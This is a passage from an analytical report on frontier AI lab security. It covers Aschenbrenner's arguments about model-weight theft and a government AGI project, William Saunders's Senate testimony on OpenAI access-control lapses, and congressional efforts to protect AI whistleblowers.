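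Aschenbrenner's demand that finished models run on computers with no outside connection goes further than RAND's SL5, which requires isolation only for weights that are not in production use. A company can't offer a public chatbot from isolated computers, so if he means this literally, the most powerful models could not be ordinary commercial products. He argues that a lab in an intelligence explosion would run its automated researchers on the same computers as its finished models, so a thief could find the same weights there. He also told Patel that the largest clusters should be in the United States or allied democracies, because a government that controls the building can copy the weights or seize the machines.

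Aschenbrenner says only the government could provide this second round. It can vet staff intensely, threaten leakers with prison and guard sites with force. It also knows things about foreign intelligence services that private companies don't. Microsoft, for example, could not keep Russian hackers out of its executives' email. An unnamed security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal AGI weights if that were its top priority. The expert thought only something like a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent.

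The government's legal powers are the most convincing part of Aschenbrenner's argument, because a company can't jail people for leaking. The government's record of keeping secrets is less reassuring, as he admits. His list of successful espionage includes the theft of 22 million security-clearance files from the US government and an attack on an airgapped nuclear weapons programme.

Help from the NSA is also very different from a state takeover. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the blogger Dubach contrasts Aschenbrenner's claim in the essay that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement" with what Dubach calls the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner was less specific with Patel, saying the arrangement could be nationalisation, a partnership or something like a defence contract. Patel asked what the point was of beating an authoritarian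 state if it meant giving the most important technology to a top-down government. Aschenbrenner replied that the alternative was to trust the head of a private company with the same power, and that a government at least has courts and a constitution.

### The cost to research

Many researchers dislike tight security because it slows them down. Aschenbrenner accepts that it does, but he calls the problem a tragedy of the commons, in which each lab does what is best for itself and the country ends up worse off.

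In a hypothetical case, two American labs make the same discoveries. Each advances by 10 units a year without strict security and by 9 with it. China makes no discoveries but copies everything from any lab without strict security.

| | Lab B stays open | Lab B locks down |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A stays open** | A gains 10, B gains 10; US lead over China: 0 | A gains 10, B gains 9; US lead: 0 |
| **Lab A locks down** | A gains 9, B gains 10; US lead: 0 | A gains 9, B gains 9; US lead: 9 |

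If Lab A locks down alone, it falls behind Lab B and China still gets everything. A lab that cares only about its rival will therefore stay open, whatever the other does. The country benefits only if both lock down, which is a stronger reason for a rule that binds every lab than for appeals to each company's conscience.

Aschenbrenner compares keeping an edge while progressing at 90 percent of the normal rate with keeping no edge because everything leaks. Both figures are illustrative, and the choice is rarely so stark. If Chinese labs advanced by 5 units a year on their own, slowing American progress from 10 units to 9 would cut the yearly gain in the lead from 5 to 4, or by 20 percent. Security might also stop only some leaks. The trade would still be worth making if security prevented enough theft, but the SCIFs and multiple approvals on his later list would surely slow progress by more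 than 10 percent.

He has another answer that doesn't depend on the numbers. He expects the government to crack down eventually, and a lab that had tightened its security gradually would suffer less than one that started from nothing.

### A prediction with a date

Aschenbrenner predicted that "in the next 12-24 months, we will leak key AGI breakthroughs" to China, and that the leak would become the security establishment's greatest regret of the decade. Counted from publication, that period runs from June 2025 to June 2026.

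He was brave to give a date, but his forecast is hard to check because he didn't name the breakthroughs and a successful spy leaves little evidence. If a Chinese lab starts using a new American method, the lab may have stolen it, hired someone who knew it, worked it out from published hints or invented it independently. He also varies his wording, writing in one passage that the leak "may well" happen without better security and elsewhere stating it as a fact. He told Patel that he was not confident the secrets would stay unprotected, "but it's just not happening."

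### Whether the timeline was too short

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) argued that predictions of AGI by 2027 rested on several unproven assumptions. He wrote that language models could not reason, that high-quality training data might run out and that nobody knew how to stop models from making things up. GPT-4 got fewer than 10 percent of arithmetic problems right once the numbers reached five digits. On ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, the best model scored 43 percent, compared with an average of 84 percent for people.

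Later developments have weakened this evidence. By October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reported that AI coding agents had taken on a crucial role in building AI. Many people expected AGI within a decade, and a few thought it had already arrived. Aschenbrenner judged the pace of progress more accurately than Kannegieter did, whether or not AGI arrives in 2027.

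Kannegieter's point about policy has held up better. He warned that leaders who believe their country's future will be decided in three years can justify almost anything, and he pointed to the red scares and the Vietnam War. An extra decade would leave time for safety research and for building trust between governments.

Some of Aschenbrenner's proposals depend much more than others on when AGI arrives. A company that can't stop an employee from pasting its code into a notes application should fix that no matter when AGI arrives. Airgapped military sites are much harder to justify if AGI is far away, and secrets stolen in 2024 would be worth less after ten years of further discoveries.

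### Whether talk of a race brings one about

In *Will Leopold Awaken the Chinese Giant*, the writer Hanania agreed that some of the security proposals were easy improvements but thought the essay itself was dangerous. He argued that governments often copy what their peers treat as normal, and that China has repeatedly taken its ideas from the West. In biotechnology, for example, some Americans had predicted that China would breed genetically enhanced children to gain power, but a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for editing a baby's genes. Hanania thought this was because no Western government treated genetic enhancement as a matter of national security.

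He was less worried about Xi Jinping reading the essay than about American officials adopting its outlook and Chinese officials then copying them. He suggested securing the labs quietly.

Aschenbrenner had considered the risk. He told Patel that it was "a tough trade-off" and that people in China would read him. But he said that AGI was no longer an obscure idea and that the United States could not prepare without broad support from both parties. He also said he probably wouldn't have spoken out if the labs had been able to resist ordinary espionage. This is a fair answer about the labs' weaknesses, which Chinese intelligence presumably knew about already. It is less convincing about the rest of the essay, because he was relying on China's leaders not yet caring about AGI while publicly explaining its importance.

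More than two years later, Rendall and colleagues judged that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, although the narrative of an AI race had taken hold in the United States. The essay had not produced the Chinese crash programme that Hanania feared, and Aschenbrenner's expectation that rapid progress would alert China's leaders to AI's importance had not clearly come true either.

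A country can also harm itself by believing in a race that isn't happening. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) draws this lesson from the Manhattan Project. Several of its scientists later thought that false beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made them less cautious. They had even accepted a small risk that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. The paper therefore recommends that any government AGI project spend heavily on finding out how far China has really got.

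This complicates the story about graphite. Fermi's silence may have kept Germany on the wrong path, but the Americans didn't know how far behind the Germans were and kept hurrying. When Patel raised the scientists' regrets, Aschenbrenner replied that they regretted the weapon itself and would have regretted it however it was built. That may be true of some of them, but his reply doesn't address the risks they took because they misjudged Germany's progress.

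### Science and immigrant researchers

Aschenbrenner opens his chapter with the physicist Niels Bohr insisting that secrecy must never enter physics, and he clearly thinks Bohr was wrong. Kannegieter worried that a panic over AGI would lead the government to nationalise labs or limit the role of foreign researchers, which would stifle the collaboration needed to solve the hard problems.

Protecting the leading labs' work from spies would have done little further harm to open science in 2024, because those labs had already stopped publishing. Aschenbrenner jokes in a footnote that American labs share their advances with Chinese researchers but not with American ones.

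The danger to immigrant researchers is more serious. In *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, thezvi thought immigration was a key omission from the essay. He wanted the United States to recruit talented researchers from China while it still could, and doubted that all of them wanted the Communist Party to win. A clearance system that treats foreign ties as a risk would make that recruitment harder. Aschenbrenner, who was born in Germany, doesn't explain in the chapter how his vetting would apply to foreign-born staff. Even American researchers might object to working in sealed rooms under constant watch with less freedom to resign.

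### Whether better security makes the race more dangerous

According to thezvi, if China can steal the model weights, the United States is always potentially in a close race, and there is no point in developing software faster until it can prevent the theft. Poor security therefore gives a rational government a reason to slow down. Better security would remove that reason and might make officials confident enough to race harder.

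Katzke and Futerman (2024) make a more thorough case in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They argue that if a rival can steal the technology from an American project, it keeps up and the project gains nothing, but if it can't, it could face permanent defeat and may attack the data centres first. Tight security could even help the attacker by concentrating the work at a few sites.

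Katzke and Futerman consider three reasons a rival might hold back and find none of them reassuring. If the rival doesn't understand what is at stake, the United States has no reason to race. The United States might try to hide the project, but a project on this scale is very hard to hide. If the rival thinks it can still win, it must be close behind, which leaves no spare time for safety. They add that a hurried project is more likely to lose control of its own system, and that even a successful one could give a few Americans enough power to end democracy at home.

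They model the choice as a trust dilemma. In their example, two countries that both hold back get 10 points each, and two that both race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Each country therefore does best by doing what it expects its rival to do. If a country thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back earns it 10*p* points on average, and racing earns it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, and even imperfect inspections could give a government that much confidence.

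The result depends on racing alone being worth only 2 points. If a side could expect more than 10 from racing alone, racing would be the better choice whatever the other side did, and the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner's view is close to this second case. He told Patel that nuclear arms control worked in the 1980s because both sides had thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. With superintelligence, he said, a country that broke an arms control agreement and got three months ahead could win outright.

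Aschenbrenner did want a deal with China eventually. He hoped the United States and its allies would first build a lead so clear that both sides knew who would win, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise to leave it alone. This would work only "if we lock it down." But Katzke and Futerman expect a rival to consider attacking when the United States has a clear and secure lead. Aschenbrenner didn't deny the danger, and thought the United States might have to threaten nuclear retaliation to protect its data centres, which he called "a terrible option."

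The essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023) points to another weakness in the plan. Whoever gets AGI first must also stop everyone else from getting it later. Security can preserve a lead for a time, but a government would still have to decide what to do with that lead. Rendall and colleagues mention analysts who think espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Like Aschenbrenner, those analysts believe the labs leak, but they see this as a reason to question whether a lead is worth racing for.

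These objections apply mainly to the race and the government project. Nobody in this debate argues that OpenAI should have left its secrets easy to steal to keep the peace. The danger from terrorists and rogue states is a reason to protect weights even if Washington and Beijing agree to slow down.

### The author's investment firm

Kannegieter also pointed out that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on his own thesis. The firm's first backers included Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, all well known in the technology industry. Aschenbrenner told Patel that if markets fully accepted that AGI was coming, investors who had prepared for it might make a hundred times their money. An undated course page from Aalborg University lists the fund at over $1.5 billion.

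Aschenbrenner gave Patel two reasons for starting the firm besides profit. He wanted the freedom to speak, since almost everyone who understood AI worked at a lab or in another job that limited what they could say. He also wanted to build a "brain trust" that could advise important people. He admitted that the firm would not do well if he was wrong about AGI arriving this decade.

Aschenbrenner therefore had a financial interest in his forecasts of fast AI progress. His fund bets on that progress and benefits when other investors come to expect it too, which is a good reason to check his forecasts against those of people with less at stake. The fund has no obvious interest in airgapped data centres or a state takeover of the labs, which could hurt the companies it invests in. He told Patel that nationalisation was one of the things his firm would have to "get right".

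## William Saunders's testimony to the Senate

Three months after Aschenbrenner published his essay, Saunders gave his own warning in a setting where senators could question him and a deliberate lie could be a crime. He spoke on the afternoon of 17 September 2024 to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, was in the chair, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the ranking member, meaning the senior Republican. The official hearing page, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024), lists four witnesses:

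- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023
- Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher who had become chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models
- David Evan Harris, who worked on election integrity and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company Meta from 2018 to 2023
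- Saunders

Blumenthal swore in all four witnesses and later entered their written testimony into the record. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) is a lightly edited text of the whole session.

The subcommittee had held five earlier hearings on AI since 2023. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, including the one where Saunders testified, and found that the technology industry dominated them. Earlier witnesses included Altman, as well as Anthropic's chief executive and Microsoft's president. Leach argues that senators often adopted the industry's beliefs that AI would bring enormous benefits, that nobody could stop it, and that American companies were building it in the service of American values.

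Hawley opened the September hearing with a similar complaint. He said that executives with money at stake had given the subcommittee "rosy predictions", and that people who had worked inside the companies could now test those predictions.

### What Saunders said about theft

In one sentence of a short statement, Saunders told the senators that while he was at OpenAI there were "long periods of time" when vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of others bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced AI systems, including GPT-4. He added that OpenAI said publicly that it took security seriously but had not made it a priority internally.

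Saunders described an opportunity for theft but did not allege that anyone had stolen anything. He named no flaw and gave no dates. He had left OpenAI in February 2024, seven months before the hearing, so he had no first-hand knowledge of its security when he testified.

Any period in which Saunders could have stolen GPT-4 must have fallen between the time OpenAI had a working version, some months before the model's release in March 2023, and February 2024. Within those limits, "long" could mean several weeks or most of a year. The plural "periods" suggests that OpenAI closed at least some of the gaps and that others opened later, but Saunders did not say so.

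Saunders's testimony is also vague about how many people could have committed a theft. His written testimony referred to "hundreds of other engineers", but at the hearing he said "hundreds of other employees at the company". The Decoder quoted the written sentence, while TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* reported that the flaws would have let "employees" in. If he meant only engineers, exploiting the flaws may have required a technical account and the skill to use it. OpenAI's controls were considerably worse if he meant employees in general. He may have just changed a word as he read aloud, and the narrower claim about engineers is safer to rely on.

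The word "bypass" matters more, because RAND's suggested ceilings on access concern authorised staff, while Saunders was talking about people who could get in without permission. If he was right, OpenAI could have kept its list of authorised people very short and still had hundreds of potential thieves. RAND's SL3 is meant to remove this kind of weakness. The weakness would also have helped outsiders, since a foreign intelligence service would have needed to recruit only one of those hundreds of people or take over one of their accounts.

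A thief who gets past access controls still has to move a very large file out of the company, preferably without anyone noticing. Saunders said "steal", which implies that he thought the whole theft was possible, but he did not say whether OpenAI would have detected the copying or could have traced it afterwards.

Saunders also did not explain how he knew that hundreds of colleagues could exploit the flaw. A researcher who works with models every day could easily come across a folder with the wrong permissions, but he would need some idea of what his colleagues' accounts allowed to know that they could open it too. He could plausibly have known this if the flaw affected every ordinary engineering account.

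During the same period, OpenAI wrote in a public update for the November 2023 UK AI Safety Summit that it was continuing to invest in "insider threat safeguards" to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. That statement and Saunders's could both be true, because a company can invest in safeguards that still have weaknesses. But readers of the update alone would not have guessed that hundreds of people might be able to take GPT-4.

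### Why the gaps might have lasted

Later in the hearing, Blumenthal asked whether AI companies reward employees for making products safer or for getting them to market quickly. Saunders replied that one of OpenAI's goals was "maintaining research velocity", so it was reluctant to adopt security measures that gave researchers extra work or slowed them down.

This remark received less attention than the claim about GPT-4, but it gives a reason why known flaws might go unfixed. It is also consistent with Aschenbrenner's complaint that OpenAI called security its top priority until security required sacrifices.

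Harris and Mitchell described a related problem from their own careers. A man Harris met at Facebook told him that he avoided safety teams because their best possible result was that nothing happened, which is hard to put in a performance review. Mitchell said that people who work on safety get promoted more slowly, so fewer of them reach positions where they could change the company. Both were talking about safety and ethics, but security staff have the same problem because it is just as hard to take credit for preventing a theft.

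Blumenthal also brought up Jan Leike, the former co-leader of the Superalignment team, who had explained his resignation in a post on X. Fortune (2024) quoted Leike's complaint that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Blumenthal read out a different passage, in which Leike said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities until they reached a breaking point. Leike thought OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generation of models. His list of subjects that needed work began with security and also included confidentiality, and he was concerned that the company was not on course to get them right.

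When Blumenthal asked the witnesses whether they agreed, Saunders said that Leike had been his manager for much of his time at OpenAI and that he respected Leike's judgement. He then said that security has to come early because some future model might help a novice make a biological weapon or carry out an unprecedented cyberattack. A company would first need to "nail security", he said, so that nobody could steal such a model before the company had worked out what it could do.

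The order he proposed makes sense because developers often discover what a model can do by testing it after training, when the weights already exist and a thief can copy them. If a company waits for alarming test results before it tightens security, someone may already have stolen the weights.

Leike's post makes Saunders's account more credible, since a senior manager was also unhappy about security. But Leike did not mention any flaw or say that staff could steal GPT-4. Leike, Saunders and Aschenbrenner had all worked on the same team, so they may have formed their opinions partly by talking to each other.

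### The remedies he asked for

Saunders did not ask Congress for a security standard for model weights. Nor did he propose a limit on access, a required RAND level or a duty to report break-ins. His requests were more general:

- a clear point of contact in government for employees who want to report a problem
- legal protection for whistleblowers, including those who report a risk to society that breaks no law
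- testing by outsiders before and after a company releases a model, with a duty to share the results
- an independent oversight organisation and compulsory transparency, as in a framework for AI legislation that Blumenthal and Hawley had drafted
- rules, announced in advance, that apply once tests show that a model has dangerous capabilities

Saunders had reasons to keep the list broad. The four witnesses had different worries, and he told the senators that they could find common ground on solutions. *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) contains six proposals that overlap heavily with his and also lack a security standard. Saunders had also been campaigning for employees' right to speak. He attached the "Right to Warn" letter to his testimony, and a month earlier he and Daniel Kokotajlo had sent California's leaders a *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* (2024) about a state AI bill.

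Some of these measures could still improve security. Toner pointed out that existing whistleblower laws may not protect AI company employees, because many of the practices that worry them are legal. An engineer who reported a hole in the controls around a model might therefore lack protection. Toner also wanted licensed auditors who could examine a company's confidential information without publishing it. Such an auditor could have checked Saunders's claim.

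His last proposal fits less well with what he said about theft. He wanted new requirements to apply only when tests showed that a model had reached a dangerous level, but he also said that a company must secure a model before it knows what the model can do. If those requirements include strong security, the security would come too late. Companies could avoid this by testing unfinished versions during training or by securing every large model from the start. Saunders did not discuss either option.

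### What the senators asked

Seven senators asked questions, and none of them followed up directly on the theft claim.

| Senator | Main subjects of questions |
|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Safety teams, Leike's post, whistleblowers, incentives, elections, sexual images of children, open models, innovation, the arrival of AGI |
| Josh Hawley (Republican) | Whether Altman had misinformed OpenAI's board, the company's safety testing, China |
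| Dick Durbin (Democrat) | Whether the government has enough expertise to regulate AI |
| John Kennedy (Republican) | Labels on AI content, licences, liability |
| Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Journalism, election deepfakes |
| Alex Padilla (Democrat) | Government testing of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, the science of training data |
| Marsha Blackburn (Republican) | Online privacy, AI systems that act on their own |

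Blumenthal was the only senator who questioned Saunders, and he did so only in questions to the panel. Blackburn came closest to following up when she began, "Mr. Saunders, to the point you were just making", shortly after he had talked about securing dangerous models against theft. But she went on to argue for an online privacy law, and asked Toner about Meta's use of British users' posts to train its AI.

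*How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account written for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives the same impression. Its list of the harms that worried the lawmakers includes election interference, deepfakes, voice cloning, warfare and bioweapons, but not the theft of models.

The senators discussed model weights only when talking about companies that publish them. Harris warned that a company can never get weights back once it has released them, and asked Congress not to exempt open-weight models from AI laws. Nobody pointed out that stolen weights cannot be recovered either.

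The senators may have had innocent reasons for not asking about the security flaws. Each had five minutes at a time, there was a vote during the hearing, and several members were moving between meetings. Deepfakes and scams were already hurting their constituents. A public hearing is also a bad place to describe security flaws in detail. But the senators could safely have asked when the flaws existed, whether Saunders had reported them, who at OpenAI knew and whether the company had fixed them, and Congress could then have checked his answers.

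They missed a similar opportunity with Toner. She was on OpenAI's board when it learned of the 2023 breach, which had been public knowledge for ten weeks by the time of the hearing. Nobody asked her what the board had learned or how it had responded, though she was careful about her duty of confidentiality and might have declined to answer. Five senators had, however, raised the subject in July, when they asked OpenAI how it kept out foreign adversaries in a letter that Senator Schatz's office published.

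Blumenthal closed by saying that he was learning a lot, regretted having to stop, and hoped to continue the conversation. He did not invite written questions, which senators often send to witnesses after a hearing. The printed record of an earlier hearing in the series, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), includes witnesses' answers to such questions. The official page for the 2024 hearing contains only the four witnesses' testimony, so it does not show whether any senator asked Saunders about the flaws in writing.

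### China as a reason not to regulate

At the end of his time, Hawley asked Toner about China. He said witnesses had been telling the subcommittee for a year and a half that the United States must not lose the race, and that they usually concluded Congress should do little or nothing. Leach gives several examples of this reasoning, including one from the fifth hearing, where the head of the AI company DeepMedia warned senators against copying China's "state-driven approach" and contrasted it with America's market-driven one.

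Toner had studied Chinese AI for years and had lived in Beijing. She told Hawley that competition with China was serious but that people used it as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". She said China regulated its own AI companies quite heavily and was struggling to keep up with the United States, with a weak economy and limited access to advanced chips. In her written testimony, she concluded that China was far from being able to overtake the United States.

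She also denied that regulation must slow companies down. Surveys showed that customers were less likely to use a product if its description mentioned AI, so rules that made people trust the technology could help the industry. When Blumenthal returned to the subject later, she said that banks had developed better card security after a rule change made them pay for fraudulent use of credit cards.

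Her judgement that China was behind applied to 2024 and could go out of date, but her argument that some rules do no harm to innovation doesn't depend on it. The banking example suits model theft better than the uses she had in mind. A lab whose weights are stolen bears only part of the damage, because the stolen model can also endanger people with no connection to the company. If the law made labs pay for more of that damage, they would have a stronger reason to prevent it.

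Saunders connected China to security when he answered the same question from Blumenthal. He described a case in which an American company builds a cutting-edge system and a foreign government steals it before anyone understands it is dangerous. The two countries could then be in a standoff, each afraid that the other would use it. He called this "a way that we would all lose", and said the United States could not have a lead without being very careful about security.

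Aschenbrenner feared that a theft would let China catch up and perhaps win. Saunders worried more about two governments holding a system that neither understood, which would be dangerous whoever was ahead. Both fears make competition with China, the industry's usual argument against regulation, a reason for security rules. A rule that prevented theft would help the US stay ahead even if it slowed researchers somewhat. Hawley's complaint about China being used as an excuse was a natural opportunity to make this argument, but he and Toner discussed regulation in general.

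By the time Saunders brought up a stolen model, Blumenthal was the only senator still asking questions. In the same answer, Saunders had also warned that an AI disaster could set the industry back as Chernobyl had set back nuclear power. Blumenthal responded to that warning, comparing an AI disaster to a listeria outbreak at a food company, but did not address the stolen model.

### OpenAI's response and the evidence since

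OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to the theft claim. TechTarget's report on the hearing repeated the claim and included no comment from the company.

OpenAI had, however, announced security changes the day before. In *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), it said that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent committee of the board, with the power to delay the release of a model. The company was also hiring more people for its round-the-clock security teams and "pursuing expanded internal information segmentation", which means dividing up information so that fewer employees can reach each part.

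These measures address the sort of problem Saunders described. They are not an admission of serious flaws, since a growing company would want to restrict access anyway, and the 90-day review that preceded the announcement may have ended that week by coincidence. But OpenAI was still working on separating its information in September 2024, seven months after Saunders left. He had told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and other former employees doubted it would be ready in time.

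The closest thing to corroboration came in April 2025, when Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study by Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI security. A former OpenAI researcher had told the firm about two vulnerabilities that would let a state steal model weights. Someone had reported one of them on OpenAI's internal Slack channels, but the company left it unfixed for months.

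That detail fits Saunders's reference to "long periods" well. Former insiders also told Gladstone that weak controls at many leading labs came from a preference for speed over security, and Saunders had told Blumenthal much the same. An OpenAI spokesperson told *TIME* that it was not entirely clear what the claims referred to, but that they "appear outdated" and did not reflect its current practices. The statement did not deny that the flaws had ever existed, which OpenAI would have had good reason to do if it believed that.

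The study has limits as evidence. The version that *TIME* saw left out the details of the flaws, and Gladstone sells advice on the dangers it describes. The researcher is anonymous and could be Saunders, in which case the study only repeats his claim. Even if the researcher is someone else, the two accounts may describe different problems, since Gladstone wrote about attacks by states and Saunders testified about what staff could do.

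Other evidence supports Saunders's general account but does not confirm the flaws he described. Aschenbrenner had also criticised OpenAI's security. The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the *Times* report, reports that news of the 2023 breach made some employees fear theft by China. Saunders was probably right that OpenAI's engineers could at times access models they were not supposed to. He said so under oath, former colleagues had similar concerns, and OpenAI has not contradicted him. But he is the only source for the figure of "hundreds" and the length of time, and only OpenAI has the access records that could confirm them.

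## Congress's letters to OpenAI and the bill to protect AI whistleblowers

### Why employees kept quiet

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI stood to lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned) if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, or signed it and then broke it. The agreement, part of the company's exit papers, barred them from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Daniel Kokotajlo had 60 days to sign, according to the statement that thezvi reproduced. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million. He refused to sign, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

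OpenAI backed down in stages. In June 2024, thezvi complained that the company had said only that it did not intend to enforce the clauses, which left them in people's contracts. By the end of July, OpenAI had told senators that it had voided them for all current and former employees.

Employees could not count on the law to protect them either. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" even when no law has been broken, but only for government employees. Narrower statutes protect private-sector employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as fraud against shareholders. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts.

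Whistleblower laws generally protect people who report illegal conduct, and weak security at an AI lab is usually legal. An engineer who told a senator in 2023 that his colleagues could steal GPT-4 would therefore have had trouble finding a law that barred OpenAI from firing him for it.

### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint to the SEC

Thirteen people signed the open letter of 4 June 2024, eleven of them from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Saunders and Kokotajlo gave their names. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

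- no agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no cancelling of vested equity to punish it
- an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- freedom to raise concerns in public as well, as long as trade secrets stay protected
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed

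OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Her statement did not commit OpenAI to any of the four principles.

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought some form of whistleblower protection was sensible, but objected that the signatories were asking for "carte blanche" to disclose confidential material whenever they saw fit. He wrote that lab leaders had long tolerated employees worrying about AI in public, on the one condition that nobody shared secrets.

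The signatories' demand was more limited than this suggests, because they accepted that employees should first use an anonymous internal process once an adequate one existed. But they did not say who would decide whether a process was adequate, and Achiam's objection is strong when applied to lab security. An employee who publishes details of an unfixed security flaw also tells thieves where to look. A confidential report to a regulator or Congress avoids this.

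On 1 July 2024, a group of OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. The commission's Rule 21F-17 forbids companies to hinder people from telling it about possible securities violations. According to a letter to Altman that Senator Warren's office (2024) published, the whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements:

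- banned criticism without an exception for reports to the SEC
- required the company's consent before an employee gave confidential information to federal authorities
- made the agreements themselves confidential, although they contained securities violations
- made employees give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers

The alleged consent requirement bears most on security, because an engineer could hardly warn the government about a flaw if he first needed permission from the company that had left it unfixed. The SEC was still a poor place to report such a flaw, because its rule protects reports about violations of securities law. The rule would normally cover a flaw in the controls around GPT-4 only if OpenAI had misled its investors about it.

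### The letters of summer 2024

Members of Congress sent OpenAI three letters in less than three weeks. Only the first is known to have asked about theft.

Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, sent OpenAI a letter on 22 July with four colleagues, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King. DailyAI's *Senate probes OpenAI's safety and governance after whistleblower claims* (2024) links the letter to a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o, a new model. The letter came 18 days after the *Times* disclosed the 2023 breach. The senators asked how OpenAI kept out foreign adversaries and questioned its cybersecurity policies. They also asked whether the company would let independent experts test its systems before release, keep its promise to spend 20 percent of its computing power on safety research, and stop enforcing non-disparagement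 agreements.

OpenAI first answered on X, saying that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make "protected disclosures". If the phrase has its usual legal meaning, it covers only reports that the law already protects, and most warnings about weak security are not among them. The company also cited its new Safety and Security Committee as evidence of its work on safety. One member was Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA. His appointment added expertise to the board, but the senators could not learn from it how many people were able to copy a model.

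Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent the formal reply on 31 July, almost two weeks before the deadline. The passages Warren and her co-author cited all concern employees' freedom to speak. Kwon wrote that OpenAI had opened an anonymous "Integrity Line" in March 2024, and that its handbook banned retaliation and allowed staff to report to any government agency. This permission is broader than the statement on X because it isn't limited to illegal conduct. On its face, it would let an engineer tell the FBI about a security hole, though OpenAI could change the handbook at any time.

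Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Altman on 1 August. In a 2025 press release that Capitol Releases reproduced, he said the letter was about nondisclosure agreements, so it related to security only indirectly, through the people who might report a problem. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan, both Massachusetts Democrats, wrote on 8 August and asked for answers by 22 August. Their main subjects were whistleblowers, safety reviews and Altman's personal investments, which they valued at no less than $2.8 billion. Theft was not one of them. Some of their questions would still have helped someone with a security complaint:

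- How many reports had the Integrity Line received, and how many had reached the board?
- Had OpenAI punished anyone who used it, formally or informally?
- If the handbook and an employee's contract disagreed, which of the two applied?

The last question addressed the weakness in Kwon's reply, since the handbook's protections have little effect if a contract overrides them. OpenAI does not appear to have published an answer to this letter either.

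Warren and Trahan also wrongly quoted the "Right to Warn" signatories as announcing that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The open letter contains no such sentence, although Kokotajlo gave almost exactly this reason for his own resignation. The signatories had asked every frontier lab to change, and one signatory, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers.

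By August, Congress was asking mostly about employees' freedom to speak and very little about what they might reveal. Reporters had already published OpenAI's exit agreements, which were plainly unfair and which the company could cancel with an email. Its security flaws were not public, obvious, or that easy to fix. Still, the senators and Trahan were right that outsiders have little chance of learning about such flaws unless employees can report them safely.

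### What the federal bill covers

Grassley introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers on 15 May 2025 with five cosponsors from both parties, including Schatz. Three other cosponsors, Hawley, Klobuchar and Blackburn, had asked questions at the hearing where Saunders testified. According to MeriTalk, two California representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Ted Lieu, were to lead a companion bill in the House.

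The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It forbids employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or otherwise punish them for reporting an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation".

The bill defines an AI security vulnerability as "any failure or lapse in security" that could allow a person to acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. The definition adds "including a foreign entity", so it clearly covers a weakness that Chinese intelligence could use. It also covers lapses that "could potentially" lead to a theft, so an employee can report a weakness before anyone has exploited it. "Other means" would probably include bribery of an engineer or a company's accidental release of its own model.

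An AI violation is either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

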